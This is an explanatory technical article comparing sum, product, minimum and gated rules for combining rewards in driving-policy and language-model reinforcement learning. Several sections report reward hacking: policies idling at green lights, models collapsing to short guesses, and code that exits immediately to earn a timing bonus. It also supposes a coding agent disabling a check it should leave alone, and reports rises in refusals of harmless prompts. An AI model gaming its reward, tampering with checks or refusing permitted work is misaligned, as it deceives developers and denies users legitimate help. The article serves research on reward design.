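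A collision loses the car more reward the earlier in the route it happens. The training routes are 1 km long, so a crash halfway loses the 50 points still to come plus a penalty of 1, for a total of 51. A crash 20 metres from the end loses only 3. Jaeger and colleagues saw a version of this problem in nuPlan, a second simulator that replays recorded traffic in 15-second scenes. A car could reach its destination before the scene ended and then had no more reward to lose, so policies learned to drive aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The team fixed this by adding a constant bonus for every step without a major infraction. These bonuses made up 60% of the total reward available.

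The penalty T has to be small for a different reason. A one-point penalty cancels the reward for driving 10 metres of a 1 km route, so an agent early in training that usually crashes within 10 metres would score higher by never moving. With a larger penalty, standing still would remain the better option for more of training.

### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the one used to train Roach, an earlier driving policy. The Roach reward is a sum of several terms. Hand-written rules set a desired speed, position and orientation for the car at each moment, and the reward increases as the car gets closer to these targets.

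At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red, which earned a steady reward with no risk of a collision. Most eventually stopped doing this but still approached green lights slowly. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then accelerated after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed so that the light might turn red before it arrived.

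Under the *CaRL* reward, a stationary car gets no reward because it makes no progress. This advantage comes mainly from rewarding progress, rather than from multiplying the terms. Adding progress and penalties would also give no reward for waiting, and multiplying the three Roach terms would still reward a stationary car at every red light. The other important difference is that the Roach reward has no fixed total, so a car can keep collecting it for as long as the episode lasts.

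### Small batches, large batches and more data

The team trained policies on both rewards with PPO, using two batch sizes (the number of time steps per update). They tested the policies on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km with the driving score from Leaderboard 2.0. Early stopping matters less on routes this short, because fewer infractions accumulate. Each figure is an average over five training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

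| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The summed reward worked better with small batches and collapsed with large ones. On many routes, the Roach policy hardly drove, which kept its position and orientation rewards high and gave up only the speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches reduce the randomness in updates that helps a policy escape a mediocre solution. If the total amount of data was the same, larger batches would also have meant a quarter as many updates. The Roach policy was just beginning to learn to accelerate when training ended, so it may have needed more training.

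With the best batch size for each reward, the driving scores are 38 and 34, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The stronger argument for the CaRL reward is that it tolerates large batches, which let developers collect data on many simulators at once. Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million time steps, and batches from 1,024 to 16,384, raised the same set-up's driving score from 31 to 64.

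The final CaRL policy's rate of vehicle collisions was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, while its average route completion was only slightly higher, at 82% compared with 77%. Its lead in driving score therefore came mostly from safer driving. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication. The Roach policy, which scored 22, had its original training settings and far less data, and the CaRL policy had a much wider view of the road and a slightly different network. Jaeger and colleagues don't report training a policy on the Roach reward with 300 million time steps.

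Even in the comparison at equal batch sizes, the two rewards differed in several ways besides the combination rule:

| | Roach | CaRL |
|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Matching a desired speed, position and orientation | Progress along the route |
| Source of guidance | Hand-written driving rules | No driving rules beyond the penalties |
| Total reward available | Grows with time | 100 points |
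| Distance from the planned path that ends an episode | 3.5 metres from a chosen lane | 30 metres from the route |

The last difference matters on roads with several lanes. Under the Roach rules, the car had to change lanes at fixed places even when another vehicle was in the way, which often led to collisions. A product of scores would have had the same problem if it also penalized the car for not changing lanes at those places.

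A planner can drive well without being trained on either reward. The planner from Gerstenecker and colleagues learned by imitating the expert program, so its training didn't need a formula for trading progress against safety. It later scored 74.7 on the same 36 routes, more than ten points above CaRL.

### When adding the softer scores worked better

A second experiment in *CaRL* comes closer to comparing a product with a sum. The nuPlan simulator has its own measure of driving, which uses both:

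nuPlan score = (product of the basic checks) × (weighted average of the softer scores)

The basic checks cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making at least some progress. Failing a critical one, such as the collision check, reduces the whole score to zero. The softer scores are progress (weight 5), time to collision (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2).

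Jaeger and colleagues trained one policy on their usual reward and another on a version that added the softer scores with these same weights. Colliding or leaving the road still ended the episode in both.

| Measure, with recorded traffic | Softer scores multiplied | Softer scores added |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score | 91.25 | 93.87 |
| At-fault collision score | 97.36 | 97.23 |
| Progress | 94.44 | 96.14 |
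| Comfort | 89.09 | 97.14 |

The additive version was better overall and about equally good at avoiding collisions. It also had twice as much training data, so the formula may not explain all of the improvement. The reward also now used the same weights as the test, which helped. Still, the result suggests that a developer can safely add a comfort score to a progress score if a separate rule protects against collisions.

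In early experiments, the same additive reward did worse in CARLA, where the policy got stuck standing still. A stationary car obeys the speed limit, is perfectly comfortable and is unlikely to be on course to hit anything, so with these weights it can earn 11/16, or 69%, of the available reward. In nuPlan, training soon moves away from that solution because the car starts each scene at the speed a human driver had reached, and replayed traffic may run into it if it stops. Multiplying by progress removes the incentive to stay still, since zero progress makes the whole product zero.

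### Penalties that never reach zero

A policy that has just started learning breaks almost every rule, so penalty factors of zero would leave it with no training signal. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the factor for a soft penalty above zero when a policy at that stage can't avoid the penalty. Their comfort factor covers six limits on acceleration, turning and jerkiness, and even a car that breaks all six keeps half its reward. As with the collision warning, the comfort penalty lasts 50 seconds in CARLA, so a factor of zero would remove the reward for a large part of each drive. The factors for speeding and lane position can reach zero, but those penalties last only one time step, and a car can recover by slowing down or steering back.

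In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) train a policy on recorded driving instead of by trial and error, and score its planned movements in blocks of 3.2 seconds. The reward at each step multiplies progress by six factors: drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. Comfort can't fall below 0.5, and the other five can't fall below 0.1. The aim is for bad driving to reduce the reward for progress without turning it into a penalty.

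A floor also limits how much the safety score can lower the product. If one factor is at its floor of 0.1 and the rest are at 1, a car making full progress gets the same product as a car that breaks no rules but makes a tenth of the progress. Once a factor has reached its floor, breaking the rule more severely doesn't lower the product further. This would be a serious weakness if the product were the only protection, so Selim and colleagues also subtract separate penalties when the car comes close to leaving the road or hitting something. If it collides or goes more than half a metre off the road, the whole block scores −5 and gets no credit for what might have followed. They also cap progress at the distance the speed limit allows, so a car can't make up for a low factor by speeding.

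Floors don't guarantee a useful signal either. With two factors at 0.1, the car keeps 1% of its reward for progress, and with all six at their lowest it keeps 0.0005%. The difference in reward between moving and standing still is then so small that errors in the policy's estimates could easily hide it. Floors work best when they are fairly high or when only a few factors are likely to be low at once.

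*CRAFT* (2026), another method for training driving policies, similarly borrows from CaRL. It uses a multiplier to penalise departures from the route, the lane centre and the right heading, and caps the value used for each departure. It penalises collisions separately. Neither 2026 paper reports results for different floors or caps, so the case for any particular value rests on the reasoning behind it.

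## A direct comparison of combination rules in language-model training

Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the combination rule than OpenAI's experiments or the driving experiments did. They trained the same language models on the same data for the same number of steps and changed only how two scores entered training. One score was correctness, and the other was either brevity or a deliberately flawed bonus. Neither measured safety, so the results apply to safety only by analogy.

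### Why the easier score wins

Their theorem concerns a single prompt, two yes-or-no scores and three possible behaviours. With correctness and brevity as the scores, the behaviours are giving up, which earns nothing, guessing, and working the problem out. The last two have these chances of earning each result:

| Behaviour | Both points | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
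| Guessing | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Working it out | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

A guess is always short and is right with probability η. Working out the answer earns both points with the same probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it still gets the right answer with probability ρ.

The theorem covers any rule that treats the two scores alike, pays more for one point than for none, and never pays less for two points than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of guessing towards 1, wherever training starts. The argument has four steps:

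1. With probability η, each behaviour earns both points, so this case favours neither.
2. Otherwise, guessing earns one point for certain, and working it out earns one point only with probability ρ.
3. The rule pays the same for either point, so guessing earns more on average, by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of a point.
4. An answer's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises. Guesses therefore get a higher average advantage whatever the current mix of behaviours, and as they become more common they also collect more of the updates.

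With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the sum averages 1.10 for guessing and 1.01 for working it out. Li and colleagues calculated how a policy would change if it started by working it out 45% of the time, guessing 5% and giving up 50%. Working it out becomes more common at first because its average reward is higher than that of giving up. Guessing then overtakes it and passes 99% after about 10,000 updates.

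GRPO is optimizing the formula correctly here, since guessing does earn more under it. By the theorem, guessing still replaces the better behaviour even if the better behaviour starts out more common. Whether this result is bad depends on how much the developer values correctness and brevity. If those values really are w_P and w_A, guessing is the worse outcome only when ρ · w_P > w_A.

The theorem doesn't cover the product or the minimum because both give zero reward for a single point. With both rules, guessing and working out the answer earn the same average reward, η, so the model predicts no advantage for either strategy.

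### The results

The guessing model described earlier came from a larger set of experiments, in which Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They gave one point for a correct answer and a second point either for an answer under 200 tokens, as before, or for any negative answer, a rule that imitates a bug in a grading program. The true answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems.

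The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts. MO-GRPO puts the two scores on the same scale before adding them.

| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
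| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

The gate, which counts the second score only when the answer is correct, was the only rule that worked in all four columns. On the 4B model, it also cut the average answer from 310 tokens to 175, but accuracy on a single attempt was 43.8%, compared with 50.3% for training on correctness alone.

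The ranking of the other rules differs from column to column. With the negative-answer bonus, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights nearly matched correctness alone on the larger model but failed completely on the smaller one, while the minimum did the reverse. A weight tuned on a small model could therefore work poorly on a larger one.

Results also varied across other models and tasks. Llama models had to stay under 128 tokens to earn the brevity point. The 8-billion-parameter version reasoned within that limit and kept an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62 under both the sum and the minimum, close to the 0.63 it reached under the gate but below the 0.77 from training on correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the sum with the negative-answer bonus kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to an accuracy of 0.04, a drop that a short trial run would have missed.

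In a programming test, programs earned the second point by finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Training with the sum lowered the 4B model's success rate from 0.459 to 0.108, because the model learned to write programs that exit immediately. Training with the gate raised the rate to 0.585.

### Why the minimum collapsed too

For yes-or-no scores, the minimum and the product are the same rule, since each gives a reward of 1 if both scores are 1 and 0 otherwise. A short wrong guess earns nothing under either, so the collapse to guessing needs another explanation. The final 4B models in the brevity setting help explain it.

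| Reward used in training | Correct (%) | Short (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 50.3 | 19.9 | 11.8 |
| Sum | 20.7 | 100 | 20.7 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| Minimum | 20.5 | 100 | 20.5 |
| Gate | 43.8 | 70.5 | 33.2 |

Bare guesses were right, and so earned both points, about a fifth of the time. The model trained on correctness alone earned both points on only 11.8% of its answers, because most of its correct solutions were too long. Guessing therefore earned more reward on average under the minimum rule than careful solutions of ordinary length did.

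But short, careful solutions would have earned even more reward. The gate-trained model earned both points 33.2% of the time, so it would have scored higher on the minimum's reward than the model trained on the minimum. The minimum ranked the better policy first, but training failed to reach it. Before training, only 0.3% of the model's answers earned both points, so at most about 2.4% of groups of eight would have contained a rewarded answer. Guessing was probably the first reliable source of reward the model found. To improve on guessing, it would have had to try longer answers, many of which would have run over the limit and earned nothing.

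The same check gives different results for the two sums. The equal-weight sum gave its own guessing model 1.21 points per answer and would have given the gate-trained model 1.14, so training produced the behavior that the sum rewarded more. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guessing model received 0.28, while the model trained on correctness alone would have received 0.47, so here too training ended with much less reward than was available. A developer who compares formulas only by ranking finished answers would miss this kind of failure.

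The Lagrange multiplier failed in a similar way. It raised or lowered the second point's weight so that at least half the answers would earn that point. Once the model met this requirement, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B model still ended with 9-token guesses. A reward for correctness can't reinforce worked solutions once the policy has stopped producing them. A small KL penalty (0.01) didn't prevent the collapse either, and a large one (1.0) prevented nearly all learning.

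### A product that never reaches zero

With P for correctness and A for the second score, the gate is

reward = P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

This rule multiplies two factors, the second of which ranges from 1/(1 + λ) to 1. At λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, a correct and short answer scores 1, a correct but long one scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0. At λ = 0 the rule rewards only correctness, and as λ grows it approaches the plain product. Because the second factor stays above zero, long correct solutions still get some reward, and the model can then learn to shorten them.

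For this rule, Li and colleagues prove the reverse of their first theorem. If η is below 1 and ρ is above 0, GRPO's average update converges on working the problem out, from any starting point and for any positive λ. In the earlier example, guessing now earns 0.10 on average and working it out earns 0.505. In practice, λ also made little difference. As λ ranged from 0.25 to 4, the smaller model's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the sum.

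Earlier in the year, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had used a similar gate. It gave one point for a correct answer and a second if that correct answer also stayed under 4,000 tokens. The reward is therefore P + P·A, or P(1 + A), which is twice the gate at λ = 1, so GRPO computes exactly the same advantages from both. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward reached 53.3% accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 50.2% under the plain sum. The plain sum did much less damage here than in the 200-token experiments, probably because 4,000 tokens leave room to reason.

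Someone still has to decide which score comes first. Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each score alone and giving priority to the score that moves it least from its usual behaviour, reasoning that a large move suggests a shortcut. Correctness came first in every test. This would be a poor way to choose between capability and safety, because a model that already refuses readily would barely move when trained on safety alone, regardless of how much safety matters.

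### How normalisation erases a small weight

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation helps to explain why a weight of 0.1 gave so little protection. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem and none is correct, but three are short. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the short answers earn 0.1 and the others 0. After normalisation, the short answers have an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. A brevity weight of 0.001 would produce the same advantages, because only two reward levels occur and normalisation scales any gap between them to the same size.

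If one of the five long answers had been correct, it would have had an advantage of +2.61, and the short wrong answers would have fallen to −0.17. So the weight has an effect only on problems the model can sometimes solve. Li and colleagues ran their simplified model numerically with η = 0 and found that when working out the answer succeeded only 20% of the time, guessing won even if brevity had a thousandth of the weight of correctness.

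Without the division, guessing wins only if the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is above ρ. A ratio of 1 to 9 would therefore prevent this on any problem the model solves more than about 11% of the time. The team tried this version of GRPO only with equal weights, and it failed, as the formula predicts.

### Giving each score equal influence

Normalising scores after adding them also lets the more variable score dominate. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two scores are unrelated, each score's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. If the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalises each score within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

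MO-GRPO worked well in translation. The team rewarded a Llama model for accurate and easily readable Japanese, and the readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. With ordinary GRPO, the model sometimes stopped writing Japanese altogether, and the readability formula gave this output 0.99 out of 1. A separate judge preferred the model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time after training with GRPO and 68.8% after training with MO-GRPO.

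In Li and colleagues' experiments, correctness needed to take priority over brevity, and giving the two scores equal influence doesn't achieve that. When no answer in a group is correct, the correctness scores are all the same and contribute nothing, while the brevity scores still count in full. Multiplying a score by a small weight before normalisation has no effect, because normalisation cancels the weight.

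Liu and colleagues also normalise each score separately, then rescale the result across the whole batch, because GRPO loses information. If one of two answers scores zero, the other gets the same advantage whether it scored one point or two. Their method improved accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.1%, and to 57.7% when they added the gate. But the model still learned the easier length score first, and halving that score's weight barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit.

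Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, tested both methods on safety. Their score averages the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.5% with ordinary GRPO, 16.1% with Liu's method and 16.5% with another variant meant to restore lost training signal. When every answer to a harmful prompt is unsafe, rescaling can't create a difference between them. Showing the model examples of safe answers did help. In one comparison, adding them raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%.

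### If the easy point is for safety, or for capability

Applied to capability and safety, the theorem has opposite implications depending on which point is easier to earn.

If safety is easier to achieve than capability, adding the two rewards pushes the policy towards refusing everything, since a flat refusal is always safe, just as a guess is always short. The developer then keeps safety but loses capability. One of Chen and colleagues' models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, moved in this direction. Ordinary GRPO cut its harmful answers on one benchmark from 52.3% to 18.8%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. For the other three models in the main comparison, such refusals stayed at or below 6.4%.

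Now suppose capability is easier. A coding agent might always be able to finish a task by disabling a check it should leave alone, while the permitted method is unreliable. The sum then favours unsafe success, and the policy learns to act unsafely even though every safe action earns a point.

The theorem doesn't predict one of these two outcomes for every training run, because it assumes that both behaviours are equally likely to earn both points. Careful answers often earn both, but flat refusals almost never do. Under an equal-weight sum of yes-or-no scores, a flat refusal earns 1. Attempts that are useful 70% of the time and safe 60% of the time earn 1.3 on average, so training favours attempting. It would favour refusal only if the two percentages added up to less than 100.

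The effect of normalisation carries over more directly. If all the answers in a group are equally unsafe, a weighted sum ranks them by capability alone. Four such answers with capability scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, even if safety has a thousand times the weight, so the update makes the most capable unsafe answer more likely. A large safety weight stops a more capable answer from outranking a safer one in the same group, but it can't help when the group contains nothing safer. A product gives all four answers zero if their safety score is zero, so it at least doesn't reinforce the most capable one.

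### A gate anchored on safety

The gate can put safety first. With s for safety and h for helpfulness, it becomes

reward = s · (1 + λh) / (1 + λ)

Apart from a constant factor, this is s · (h + 1/λ), the product used in safe-completions with 1/λ added to every helpfulness score. The extra term pays for safety even when an answer is useless. The three answers to a partly dangerous question from earlier show the effect at λ = 1:

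| Answer | h | s | h · s | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Partial | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.340 | 0.595 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.525 |

Both rules give the partial answer the highest reward. If the policy never produces that answer, the product favours the unsafe full answer over the refusal, while the gate does the reverse. The gate also provides a training signal when a group contains only flat refusals and completely unsafe answers, which all earn zero under the product.

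The gate makes refusing more attractive in general, however. If a fully helpful answer has a probability p of scoring zero for safety and otherwise scores 1, a flat refusal is the better choice when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% at λ = 1 and 20% at λ = 0.25. Yuan and colleagues reward a refusal only if it offers something useful, while the gate also rewards a bare "no". The gate therefore relies less on the helpfulness model, but it also provides less incentive for the policy to explain its refusals. If careful attempts are rarely safe, the gate could lead to the same blanket refusal as the sum. Li and colleagues didn't test a safety anchor.

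Chen and colleagues used another rule that limits how much helpfulness can make up for low safety. For harmful prompts, the reward was the safety score alone. For harmless ones, it was the lower of the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. A refusal that scored 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty would get the average, 0.6. A useful but unsafe answer that scored 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9 would get only its safety score, 0.2. Under their full method, the model refused 1.2% of harmless prompts with this reward and 7.8% without it.

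### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that merging scores before each update makes the goals compete. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each score and one "negative" policy on answers that do badly on any of them. All the policies share one language model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the system combines their raw preferences, called logits:

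combined logits = α₁ · (helpful policy) + α₂ · (safe policy) − γ · (negative policy)

The weights satisfy α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1, and an operator can change them without retraining. Running three policies at once takes more computation, but it increased response time only from 2.01 to 2.04 seconds.

PRISM still allows capability and safety to be traded against each other. In the idealised derivation, the combined policy is the one that training with a KL penalty would produce from the reward α₁R₁ + α₂R₂, minus a penalty for failing on either score. The α weights therefore determine how much extra capability makes up for a given loss of safety, much as they would in a weighted sum. Whoever runs the model can also lower that amount after training, which makes both legitimate adjustments and misuse easier.

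For helpfulness and safety, Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions and tested it on three sets of prompts. These are the average scores from the reward models, with helpfulness first:

| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.03 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| Product | 3.02 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| Liu's method | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 4.79 / 6.33 |
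| PRISM | 3.17 / 3.65 | 3.14 / 4.15 | 4.86 / 6.36 |

PRISM led on both scores in every test, though only slightly on the last, the one most focused on safety. The scores apparently come from the same two reward models that supplied the training rewards, so PRISM could owe some of its lead to exploiting those models better.

The first two rows compare a sum with a product on real helpfulness and safety scores. Their results are practically identical, possibly because of the scale of the scores. If training multiplied raw scores like these, the exchange rate for a typical Alpaca answer was 3.03/3.49, or 0.87, compared with 1 for the sum. The product's added protection appears when safety gets close to zero, and these averages are far from zero.

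On other tasks the choice mattered more, but neither rule was consistently better. When Liang and colleagues rewarded correct answers and correct formatting on science questions, multiplying scored 44.4 and adding 41.4 on one small model, while on another adding scored 63.2 and multiplying 54.3. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared the two rules for combining quality with variety. Multiplying did better on one of three benchmarks and about the same on the others, and it required no weights to tune.
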